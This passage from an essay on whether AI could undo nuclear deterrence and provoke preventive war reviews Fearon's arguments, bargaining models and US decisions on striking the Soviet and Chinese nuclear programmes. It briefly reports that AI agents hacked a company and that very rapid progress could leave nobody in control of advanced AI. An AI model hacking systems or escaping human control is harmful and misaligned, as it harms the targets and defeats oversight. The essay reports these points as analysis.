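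Fearon first objects that if people may credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow, no defence will ever look good enough. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. For example, if AI could break into a rival's nuclear command network, the rival could "air-gap" the network, or physically disconnect it from outside computers. But someone could then propose that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to this, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be even a top-five problem in such a world. The rest of his argument assumes that AI cannot reliably control people's minds.

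Under that assumption, a state could escape nuclear vulnerability only through a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of bombs at once. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. A national air traffic system is also complicated, but it runs every day and its engineers learn from its faults. Fearon can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that a one-off attack would work.

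A strike with many steps can be likely to fail even if each step is very reliable. In a hypothetical strike with 200 independent steps that each work 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is about 82 per cent. With 2,000 steps, it falls to about 14 per cent. Raising it to 91 per cent would require each step to work about 99.995 per cent of the time.

This calculation understates the attacker's chances because it assumes no backup missiles. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time, an attacker that sends three has a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will work, provided their failures are independent. But backups don't correct a mistake that all the missiles share, so if the attacker is wrong about where a submarine is, all three will miss.

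Fearon also understates how much an attacker could test. A navy could follow a rival's submarines for years in peacetime, record how often it lost them, and practise on its own boats. But it couldn't test whether everything would work together in a real attack, against an enemy that had kept some of its wartime precautions secret. That uncertainty is enough to support his main point, since an attacker with 90 per cent confidence in each part of the plan may have far less confidence in the whole plan.

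The rival would also respond. Fearon lists many ways it could restore its ability to retaliate, some of them open to a state without advanced AI. The rival could build decoys, or choose routes and positions by a random method such as a coin toss, which an AI cannot predict without information it has no way to get. It could hide bombs on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs past determined governments, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Fearon also passes on a suggestion to move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it is concerned about American defences.

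A successful cyberattack on the command system might only buy time. The weapons would still exist once communications were restored, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before then. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are not networked and can run on technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s. AI agents can already carry out cyberattacks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite reports that OpenAI's AI agents recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Unlike Hugging Face, however, a nuclear missile does not have to be online to work.

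Another weakness of a missile shield is that the enemy can choose how to attack. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys can use up interceptors, and a smuggled bomb bypasses the shield. The enemy can also build more weapons. If the defender in the earlier illustration had 200 weapons instead of 100, the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed would fall from about 90 to 82 per cent.

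Fearon's final argument is that greater wealth doesn't enable a state to conquer a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, the bigger and stronger side usually won a war between major powers. A war between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. North Korea deters an American invasion even though it has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's. AI could make the United States many times richer without changing that.

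Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike less hopeless than it is now. He expects the threatened state to take countermeasures, which could themselves be expensive and risky. He worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis than about a planned attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders' beliefs about AI could cause a war even if the beliefs were wrong.

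### The limits of computation

According to Fearon's summary, Geist makes the stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that results from theoretical computer science show AI will never solve the sensor problem that a disarming strike poses, however powerful the computer.

Sensor fusion is the problem of combining readings from many instruments into one picture. Suppose three sensor networks each detect 20 objects, some real and some decoys. A computer has to work out which readings belong to the same object. There are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup> ways to match them (20 factorial, squared), and the number rises steeply as the defender adds decoys.

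A problem with a large number of combinations may still be solvable, though, because computers often find good answers without checking them all. Even if no method solves every case quickly, one may solve the case an attacker faces. An attacker with enough missiles could also hit every likely location without working out which one is right.

Geist's argument from missing information is stronger. If a decoy and a real launcher look identical to every sensor the attacker has, no computer can tell them apart. The attacker can get closer or build a different kind of sensor, and the defender can respond with a better decoy. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes the history Geist draws on. Armed forces have hoped to see everything since the SAGE air defence system of the 1950s, but their adversaries have kept hiding by moving and by exploiting ambiguity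 and complicated surroundings. That history favours the defender, though none of the forces searching had superintelligence.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also assumes that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. This assumption is reasonable for a large force spread over sea and land but weaker for a small one. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker has already located everything except a handful of submarines. Fearon limits his conclusion to states that have arranged their forces well, and North Korea, the example he favours, might be among the first to lose its deterrent if detection improved.

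### Superintelligence and slow defenders

Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as today's AI, and some of it does. Greater intelligence won't make it possible to travel faster than light or to learn the result of a private coin toss. His engineering objections are less secure, because they concern difficulties people can foresee with methods they already know. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

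The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it isn't evidence that a method exists. If a superintelligence estimated a 95 per cent chance of success using reasoning that no human could follow, the attacking government would have to risk its cities on that estimate. A cautious leader would probably refuse, but one whose system had been right about everything else for a year might accept. Fearon's argument that nobody could trust the estimate is weakest in that second case, because people do come to trust advisers they can't check.

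Another weakness in Fearon's argument is that he says little about what happens if the defender is too slow, though he acknowledges that its speed matters. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI is likely to bring a century's technological progress in a decade if development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that speed, a submarine designed to serve for 40 years could be out of date in four.

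His partial answer is that the attacker also needs time. Even a brilliant design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a usable weapon. But an attacker can wait until it is ready, while a defender may not know what it is defending against until the attack comes. If AI also automated the factories, as Aschenbrenner expects, the attacker would need less time.

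The measures that defenders could take quickly are often dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened state might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It might even threaten to wreck the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile at home, which no missile shield could prevent. Such measures could preserve deterrence against a superior AI power, but they would greatly increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

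### Growth and subversion

A state could also seek dominance through economic growth, without disarming anyone. Aschenbrenner thinks automation could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two rival economies started out equal and one grew by 30 per cent a year while the other grew by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade.

Fearon's auction explains why the richer state still couldn't march on its rival's capital, but the richer state could get its way in many other disputes. Goldstein and Salib observe that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough, which is why America's arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect an AI superpower to win proxy wars far more easily. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere.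 Fearon agrees that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and mentions that better targeting might help a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Weisiger is more sceptical, even about conventional war, because every successful weapon attracts countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets.

Nuclear weapons also don't protect a state from internal collapse. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued that democracies should use AI to gain a military superiority that could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 even though it had thousands of usable nuclear warheads. Western strength was only one of many causes, but the breakup shows that a state can completely lose a great-power contest without anyone testing its deterrent. Fearon's argument covers conquest and coercion on vital interests,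 but not internal collapse.

Subversion could speed up such a collapse. Fearon expects AI propaganda mainly to spread distrust and division, and considers it fanciful that AI could quickly convert most people to whatever view its owner chose. Weisiger thinks people who suspect foreign propaganda would become more hostile to the state behind it. Both may be right about mass conversion, though AI has become highly persuasive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Persuading a missile crew to disobey orders is still much harder than winning an argument. But subversion can be useful without converting people, because a government too divided to agree that it is under attack may not retaliate, and an enemy might count on that.

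Growth and subversion could therefore come close to giving a state a decisive advantage in most disputes. But a rival whose government and arsenal both survived could still threaten nuclear war over anything it considered vital.

### How long a lead would last

Rough numbers illustrate Bostrom's point about the speed of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the lead Aschenbrenner says the coalition had in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal only five years. For six months to equal 20 years, research would have to run 40 times faster. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of months could be decisive depends on a very steep acceleration of this kind, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

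There are signs that AI research has begun to speed itself up. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages are arguably visible in 2026, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. This falls well short of showing that research is running 10 or 40 times faster. Engineers need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and better code doesn't remove those limits. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify a crucial uncertainty about whether the gains shrink with each round of improvement. If they do, the leader slows down first and its rivals catch up.

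Leads between AI companies have been short so far. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI looked far ahead of Google, but by Aschenbrenner's account Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the 2025 RAND collection that company decisions were already changing the competitive balance within weeks and months. Companies hire one another's staff and sell to the same customers, so these examples are only a rough guide to how long a secretive government could stay ahead. They also come from a period when people did most of the research, and a lead could last longer if AI did it.

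A rival that is behind in AI can also still be able to defend itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a lead of one level may never be enough for dominance. If so, the leader would have to get far ahead, and its rivals would have many chances to catch up first.

A developer that has fallen behind can catch up more easily by imitating the leader. In a method called distillation, it trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and it may be able to get those answers as an ordinary customer. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model secret, but would lose the income from selling it.

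Espionage could close a gap faster still. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights, and most people place AI companies at level two or three. The thief would also need the skill and computing power to use them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could manage this. He judged that the best Chinese-made AI chips gave a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money, and noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also warned that, without much better security, the United States would give its lead away.

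A stolen model becomes outdated faster as progress accelerates. At 40 times the normal speed, a copy taken a month ago is behind by more than three years of normal progress. Theft would therefore do least to close the gap when progress is fast enough that a short lead might be decisive. But the thief would also have an automated AI researcher, and could use it to start its own acceleration a month after the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid progress makes it more likely that nobody stays in control of the most advanced systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

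Even a lead that survived theft and imitation would not be permanent by itself. A rival that kept working would eventually reach the level that had once made the leader dominant, and could use that capability to hide its weapons better or build new ones. To make its advantage last, the leader would have to stop the rival from catching up and, if it had disarmed the rival, keep it disarmed. A country that has built nuclear weapons knows how to build them again, so the leader would need to occupy it, or watch it closely for decades and be ready to attack again.

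Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and Aschenbrenner adds that robot police would never disobey. Weisiger doubts that military power translates so easily into political control. The United States had ample force in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted, and he thinks even a reliable nuclear monopoly would leave serious obstacles to world domination. Those wars may be a poor guide to an occupation by robots that don't sleep or feel sympathy, but they are a better guide to what a state could do with a lead of a year or two, before it had built enough robots to police a large country.

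## Why states start preventive wars, and why the United States did not in the early nuclear age

A government that expects its rival to gain a lasting lead has to decide whether to fight while it still can. Political scientists have worked out when fighting would be rational. American officials faced this decision twice, over the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1954 and over China between 1960 and 1964. The United States did not attack either country, even though neither could yet be sure of retaliating against it.

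### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War wastes lives and wealth, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war that would cost each side 15. Fighting would give A 45 on average and B 25, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 45 and 75. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a split.

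Governments sometimes fail to agree on a deal that would avoid war because they hide their strengths and bluff about their resolve, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. They can also fail when they know which deal would suit them both, because neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon explains preventive war by this lack of trust, known as the commitment problem.

Suppose A is growing stronger and B is declining. A wants to avoid a war now, while B is still strong, so it offers B generous terms for the next 20 years. But in five years A will be able to demand more, and no court or police force will make it honour the old terms. B knows this, so the offer is worth little to B even if A makes it sincerely.

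A declining state may attack even if it is sure that its rival never will. According to Fearon, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on imported oil.

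B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to A's new demands, A would gain much less from its growth and B would have less reason to attack now. But once A has grown, B will prefer a bad deal to a war it is likely to lose, and A knows that.

Preventive fears have been common among great powers. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. On 1914, Fearon concludes more cautiously that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself. They feared Russia's growing army, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to behave moderately in the Balkans. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

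### The condition for war

In Fearon's model, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, for ever. A proposes each division, and B either accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> today, rises to *p*<sub>2</sub> in the next period and stays there. A payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. If war costs B an amount *c*, B attacks at once when

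δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>.

Put roughly, B fights if it expects to decline by too much relative to what war would cost it.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10 today. Suppose also that A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30 to 70 per cent, and that war would lower B's payoff by 2. If B fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, so its expected payoff is 7 minus 2, or 5.

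If B waits, A can give it at most this period's entire prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, A will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. With these numbers, it will take 0.9 of the prize each period and leave B 0.1. These future shares are worth 0.9 to B today, so peace is worth at most 1.9 to B, and B attacks. A permanent split of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, more than either could expect from war, but A cannot commit itself to keeping it.

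A smaller shift would allow a deal. If A's chance rose only from 30 to 35 per cent, A would later leave B 0.45 of the prize in each period. Peace could then be worth up to 5.05 to B, just above the 5 it could expect from war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the condition more generally. Let *V* be the present value of everything the two states could ever divide, and let *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) be what each could secure by fighting at time *t*. The most that A can credibly offer B is all of today's prize, plus whatever would remain later after A had taken what it could get by force. B fights if it can secure more than that now, which happens when

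δ*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)].

The left side is how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the value that fighting would waste. When the shift is larger than the waste, no believable offer can keep the peace. A slow shift is therefore safer than a sudden one of the same total size, because A can compensate B a little at a time.

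Powell also gives a simpler version for states that care a great deal about the future. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, B fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. With the 40-point rise in the example, B fights if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the prize. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, B does not fight if war would destroy half the prize or more, however large the shift in power.

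This result is good news for nuclear powers only if, as the model assumes, war will be just as destructive after the shift as before. In that case, even a much stronger A would leave B a share of the prize, because fighting would hurt A too. If A could later win with little damage to itself, it would have no reason to leave B anything, and B might accept far more destruction today to avoid that future. The model also makes war look too attractive in one respect, because it treats losing the whole prize as the worst possible outcome, when a nuclear war could be much worse.

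The political scientist Dale Copeland goes further than Fearon or Powell, arguing in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that states that are militarily strong but expect a deep decline typically start major wars. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) place him among writers who think large and rapid shifts in power can cause preventive wars, but they call economic shifts of that kind exceedingly rare. Few economies grow fast enough to overturn the balance of power before a rival can adjust.

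A new weapon can shift power faster. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they carry a state across an important military threshold, above all the nuclear one. His examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These attacks are a reason not to read too much into American restraint, since Israel was in a similar position and chose to strike.

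### When the rival's programme is hidden

Fearon's model assumes that both sides foresee the shift in power. But weapons programmes are often secret, a problem that Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examine. If B could see everything A was doing, A would usually not start a dangerous programme, because B would attack before A could finish. A is tempted only when it hopes to finish unnoticed. B knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone, and its target may turn out to have no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the feared weapons did not exist.

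Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe add that a programme can stall or fail. B can wait while success looks distant, because the programme may fail without a war. B has the strongest reason to attack when it thinks A is close to succeeding, so its decision depends heavily on intelligence estimates, which may be wrong by years in either direction.

A state cannot always correct a rival's mistaken estimate by admitting inspectors, because an inspector who can confirm that a site is harmless can also give the rival's air force information that would help it attack the site. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew their army was better than Russia believed, and a more accurate view might have made the tsar's government more willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan would have reduced its chances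 of winning if it had revealed its war plans.

### Calls for war on the Soviet Union

Nobody expected the American monopoly on atomic bombs to last, and it ended in August 1949. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American nuclear lead "a wasting asset" in the title of an article on the years 1949 to 1954.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the Pentagon's public reading room, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who gave reasons for acting before the American nuclear monopoly ended, and compares their reasoning to the case for stopping Hitler early. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American armed forces, though its supporters were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think they never struck first.

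Some officials advocated preventive war more openly. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the air force suspended the commandant of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks to a reporter. President Truman rejected the idea, saying "You don't prevent anything but peace," according to VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), from the book *Ethical Realism*.

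The Soviet Union could do little direct damage to the United States in these years. Soviet bombers could reach the country only on one-way missions, and the other way to attack was to smuggle a bomb into an American harbour on a merchant ship. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs in June 1950 and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. It therefore stood to lose much less from a failed first strike than it would ten years later.

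But the United States could not be sure that an attack would win the war, even while it alone had the bomb. The historian David Holloway writes that in 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to study an atomic air offensive. The committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs adopted that assumption in their emergency war plan. The Soviet army could meanwhile have marched into Western Europe.

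### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

The fullest official answer to the advocates of preventive war is in NSC-68, the April 1950 strategy paper drafted largely by Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's policy planning staff. NSC-68 concedes that the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but argues that the blow alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces might still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the war to expel them could ruin the allies the United States was trying to protect.

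NSC-68 also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would find the responsibility for it "morally corrosive". It predicted that people in other countries would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable peace, and that even victory would not settle the ideological contest with communism.

NSC-68 proposed a large military build-up as an alternative to attack or decline. It warned that the Soviet Union would have enough bombs by 1954 to put the United States in a disastrous position, and the build-up was meant to postpone that date. The hope, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68*, was that the extra time would allow "accommodation, withdrawal and frustration" to change the Soviet system. In terms of the bargaining model, the build-up was intended to reduce the shift in power so that war would no longer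 be the better option.

Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that NSC-68 aimed to build such overwhelming strength that the Soviet Union would retreat without a fight, and that it is wrongly remembered as a plan for containment. The United States began to rearm in late 1950, but the balance took two years to change, which left the Truman administration almost no time to use its new strength. This timing makes the early nuclear age a less perfect test of preventive war than it first appears. The American arsenal was too small to ensure victory while the Soviet Union had no bomb, and by the time it had become much more threatening, the Soviet Union had bombs too.

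Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and reopened the question. In a review called Project Solarium, he had three teams argue for different strategies. One team studied how to roll back Soviet gains by military and covert means, according to Hudson's *Solarium at 70*. The teams briefed Eisenhower on 16 July 1953. In the policy paper that followed, he agreed to give up rollback. But when the State Department proposed a flat ban on aggressive action involving force against Soviet bloc territory, he said he would rather leave the paragraph out.

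Eisenhower was not sure that waiting would always be right. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of staying ready indefinitely for a surprise attack. If the cost threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, he reasoned, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". He treated an attack as a serious possibility in a future where peace had become almost as bad as war.

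In 1954, Eisenhower's officers proposed going to war with the Soviet Union before it could seriously threaten the continental United States, according to *Preempt or Prevent*, a Vermont Public radio commentary. The army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, told the president that the proposal was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded", and Eisenhower rejected it. He did let Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, plan a preemptive attack in case intelligence showed that a Soviet strike was beginning. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would need a month to assemble and deliver its weapons, so LeMay could hope to detect the preparations.

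Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and a starving population. The same objection would apply to any war for lasting control of a large country. By the end of 1954, Trachtenberg writes, the U.S. government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy. Nitze regretted this, and in January 1953 he had already compared the United States to a hedgehog, too prickly to attack but little threat to anyone at a distance.

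The question of preventive war stayed open for about a decade, the period Buhite and Hamel (1990) cover in *War for Peace*. Historians still disagree about which reasons best explain why the United States did not start one. *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives most weight to a strong American aversion to starting wars. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan, who thought Stalin would take far fewer risks than Hitler had.

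The moral aversion to preventive war was real, but it probably wasn't decisive before 1950. American commanders had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, so people were troubled more by starting a war than by bombing civilians. In the years before 1950, the government did not think it could win, and that doubt was enough to restrain it, whatever its officials felt about striking first. Restraint depended more on the moral objection in 1953 and 1954, when the American arsenal was much larger. But Soviet retaliation was also becoming more dangerous by then, so no year in the period shows whether the moral objection alone would have been enough.

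American officials in 1950 had to choose between risks on poor information. Nobody could have known then that the Soviet Union was always weaker than it seemed and would eventually collapse. *Ethical Realism* relies on those facts to treat the decision against preventive war as settled, but the same decision would have looked reckless if the Cold War had later gone worse.

### Whether to bomb China's nuclear plants

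China's first bomb is a cleaner test of whether the United States would show restraint when its target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. An attack could also have been much more limited, because the Americans could hit a handful of plants without trying to conquer the country. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records to trace what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered.

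President Kennedy took the threat of a nuclear China more seriously than most of his officials did. His arms control director, William Foster, remembered him thinking aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA's director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so much that it would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson show that these discussions went well beyond talk, although Bundy later dismissed them as only that.

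In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. These ranged from propaganda through sabotage, a naval blockade and conventional air attacks on China's nuclear plants to a single tactical nuclear strike. LeMay, by then the air force chief, signed the covering memo as acting chairman. It called overt military force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. The commitment problem also applied here, since China might sign the treaty under pressure and then not keep to it.

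The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered. The Soviet Union and China had quarrelled, so Kennedy hoped for help from Moscow. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman there to negotiate the test ban and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since those without such weapons shouted the loudest.

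The planning continued without him. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid on the plants using American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He had already approved one badly prepared landing, at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and didn't want another plan "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Burr and Richelson think civilian officials ignored the suggestion.

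The most persuasive case against an attack came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff. His October 1963 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. American weapons could devastate China, which could not do the same to the United States. Johnson expected China's leaders to remain cautious and to use the bomb mainly to deter attacks on their territory and gain political influence. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that "present policies require no change".

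Kennedy and Johnson disagreed about the size of the power shift in Fearon's inequality. An attack might be worth considerable risk if the bomb would transform Asia, but it would do more harm than it prevented if the bomb would change little. The White House aide Robert Komer read the study and told Bundy that there would be "less incentive" to attack. Bundy was unconvinced, and in April 1964 he and a colleague complained that a later summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much".

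That month Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He saw benefits, since India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build a bomb if China didn't have one. But he thought the Americans might not know about every plant, and even a successful attack would delay China's program by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defences. It might also strike Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Much of the world would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack.

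Johnson was right to worry about the intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They also thought Baotou had a plutonium reactor. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory batch by mid-January 1964, but Johnson's own study judged the plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". As late as August 1964, the analysts did not expect a test before the end of the year. An American raid that year could have focused on the wrong target and left much of the programme intact.

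On 15 September 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, agreed with his senior advisers that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They left open attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, and approaching the Soviet Union again. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested the bomb on 16 October.

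The president was also cautious because he was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the argument over an attack. Robert Johnson's studies had already weakened the case for acting alone, but nobody can say whether they would have been enough to prevent an attack if Khrushchev had agreed to help. But in 1969 the Soviet Union was itself considering an attack on China, as Prebeck notes in *Preventive Attack*.

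### Restraints that a fear of lasting dominance would weaken

Both cases show that a government can hold back without mutual vulnerability. Like the players in the crisis games, American officials had several reasons for restraint, and their records don't show which would have been enough alone. Some of those reasons would no longer hold if officials believed the rival was about to gain lasting dominance.

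The expectation of a tolerable future would disappear first. Nitze and his colleagues thought a build-up could buy time for the Soviet Union to change, and Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. Neither argument would reassure a government that expected permanent subordination. In the milder version of the numerical example, where A's chance of winning a war rises only to 35 per cent, B stays at peace because it expects 0.45 of the prize in every later period. If B expected nothing in those periods, peace would be worth at most 1 to it, compared with 5 for war.

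Conventional retaliation would still be a danger. The Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in 1950 whatever the Americans believed about the future, and China could have attacked Taiwan in 1964. A government that feared permanent subordination might accept the losses from such attacks, but its allies would suffer most of them and might not accept them.

Doubts about victory would also remain, but a smaller success might now seem sufficient. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs' committee asked whether atomic bombing could defeat the Soviet Union, which is far harder than setting back a weapons programme. In 1964 a delay of four or five years did not seem worth a dangerous attack, because China would start again. A government that hoped to gain lasting dominance during such a delay would value it much more. It would still have to find the right plants, and believing more strongly in the danger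 would not help it do so.

The moral objection is the hardest to judge. NSC-68 described a Soviet Union bent on dominating the world and still called a surprise attack repugnant, but it also held that the United States could stop the Soviets by other means. When Eisenhower imagined a future with no good alternative, he thought the United States might have a duty to attack. People who would never start a war for advantage may feel obliged to start one to protect their descendants, especially if they think nobody will get a second chance.

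A government can also be wrong about how bad the future will be. Burr and Richelson found that nobody in the American government had prepared a comprehensive analysis of a nuclear China during Kennedy's first two years in office, though the prospect already alarmed him. Robert Johnson's later studies persuaded several senior officials that the United States could live fairly easily with a nuclear China, which Kennedy had called intolerable.

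## Whether belief in a decisive AI advantage revives the case for preventive attack

A government that expected AI to give its rival lasting dominance would have a stronger motive for preventive war than American officials had in 1950 or 1964. But its target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Call the country with the best AI the leading country and its rival the laggard. The argument that the laggard would attack has five premises:

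1. The laggard's government believes that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, would give the leading country a decisive advantage.
2. It believes the advantage would last.
3. No promise by the leading country can reassure it.
4. It believes an attack could stop the leading country's AI programme or delay it for a long time, and it knows when to act.
5. It thinks submission would be worse than the risk of nuclear war.

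*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), by two RAND researchers, offers the fullest framework for judging such an argument. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, what each would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their fourth variable has no counterpart among the five premises, but it can greatly affect the result.

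### Attacking while retaliation still works

Katzke and Futerman explain why the laggard would have to attack before the leading country had superintelligence. If the laggard could still deter its rival afterwards, the rival's advantage would not be decisive, and if it couldn't, an attack would come too late.

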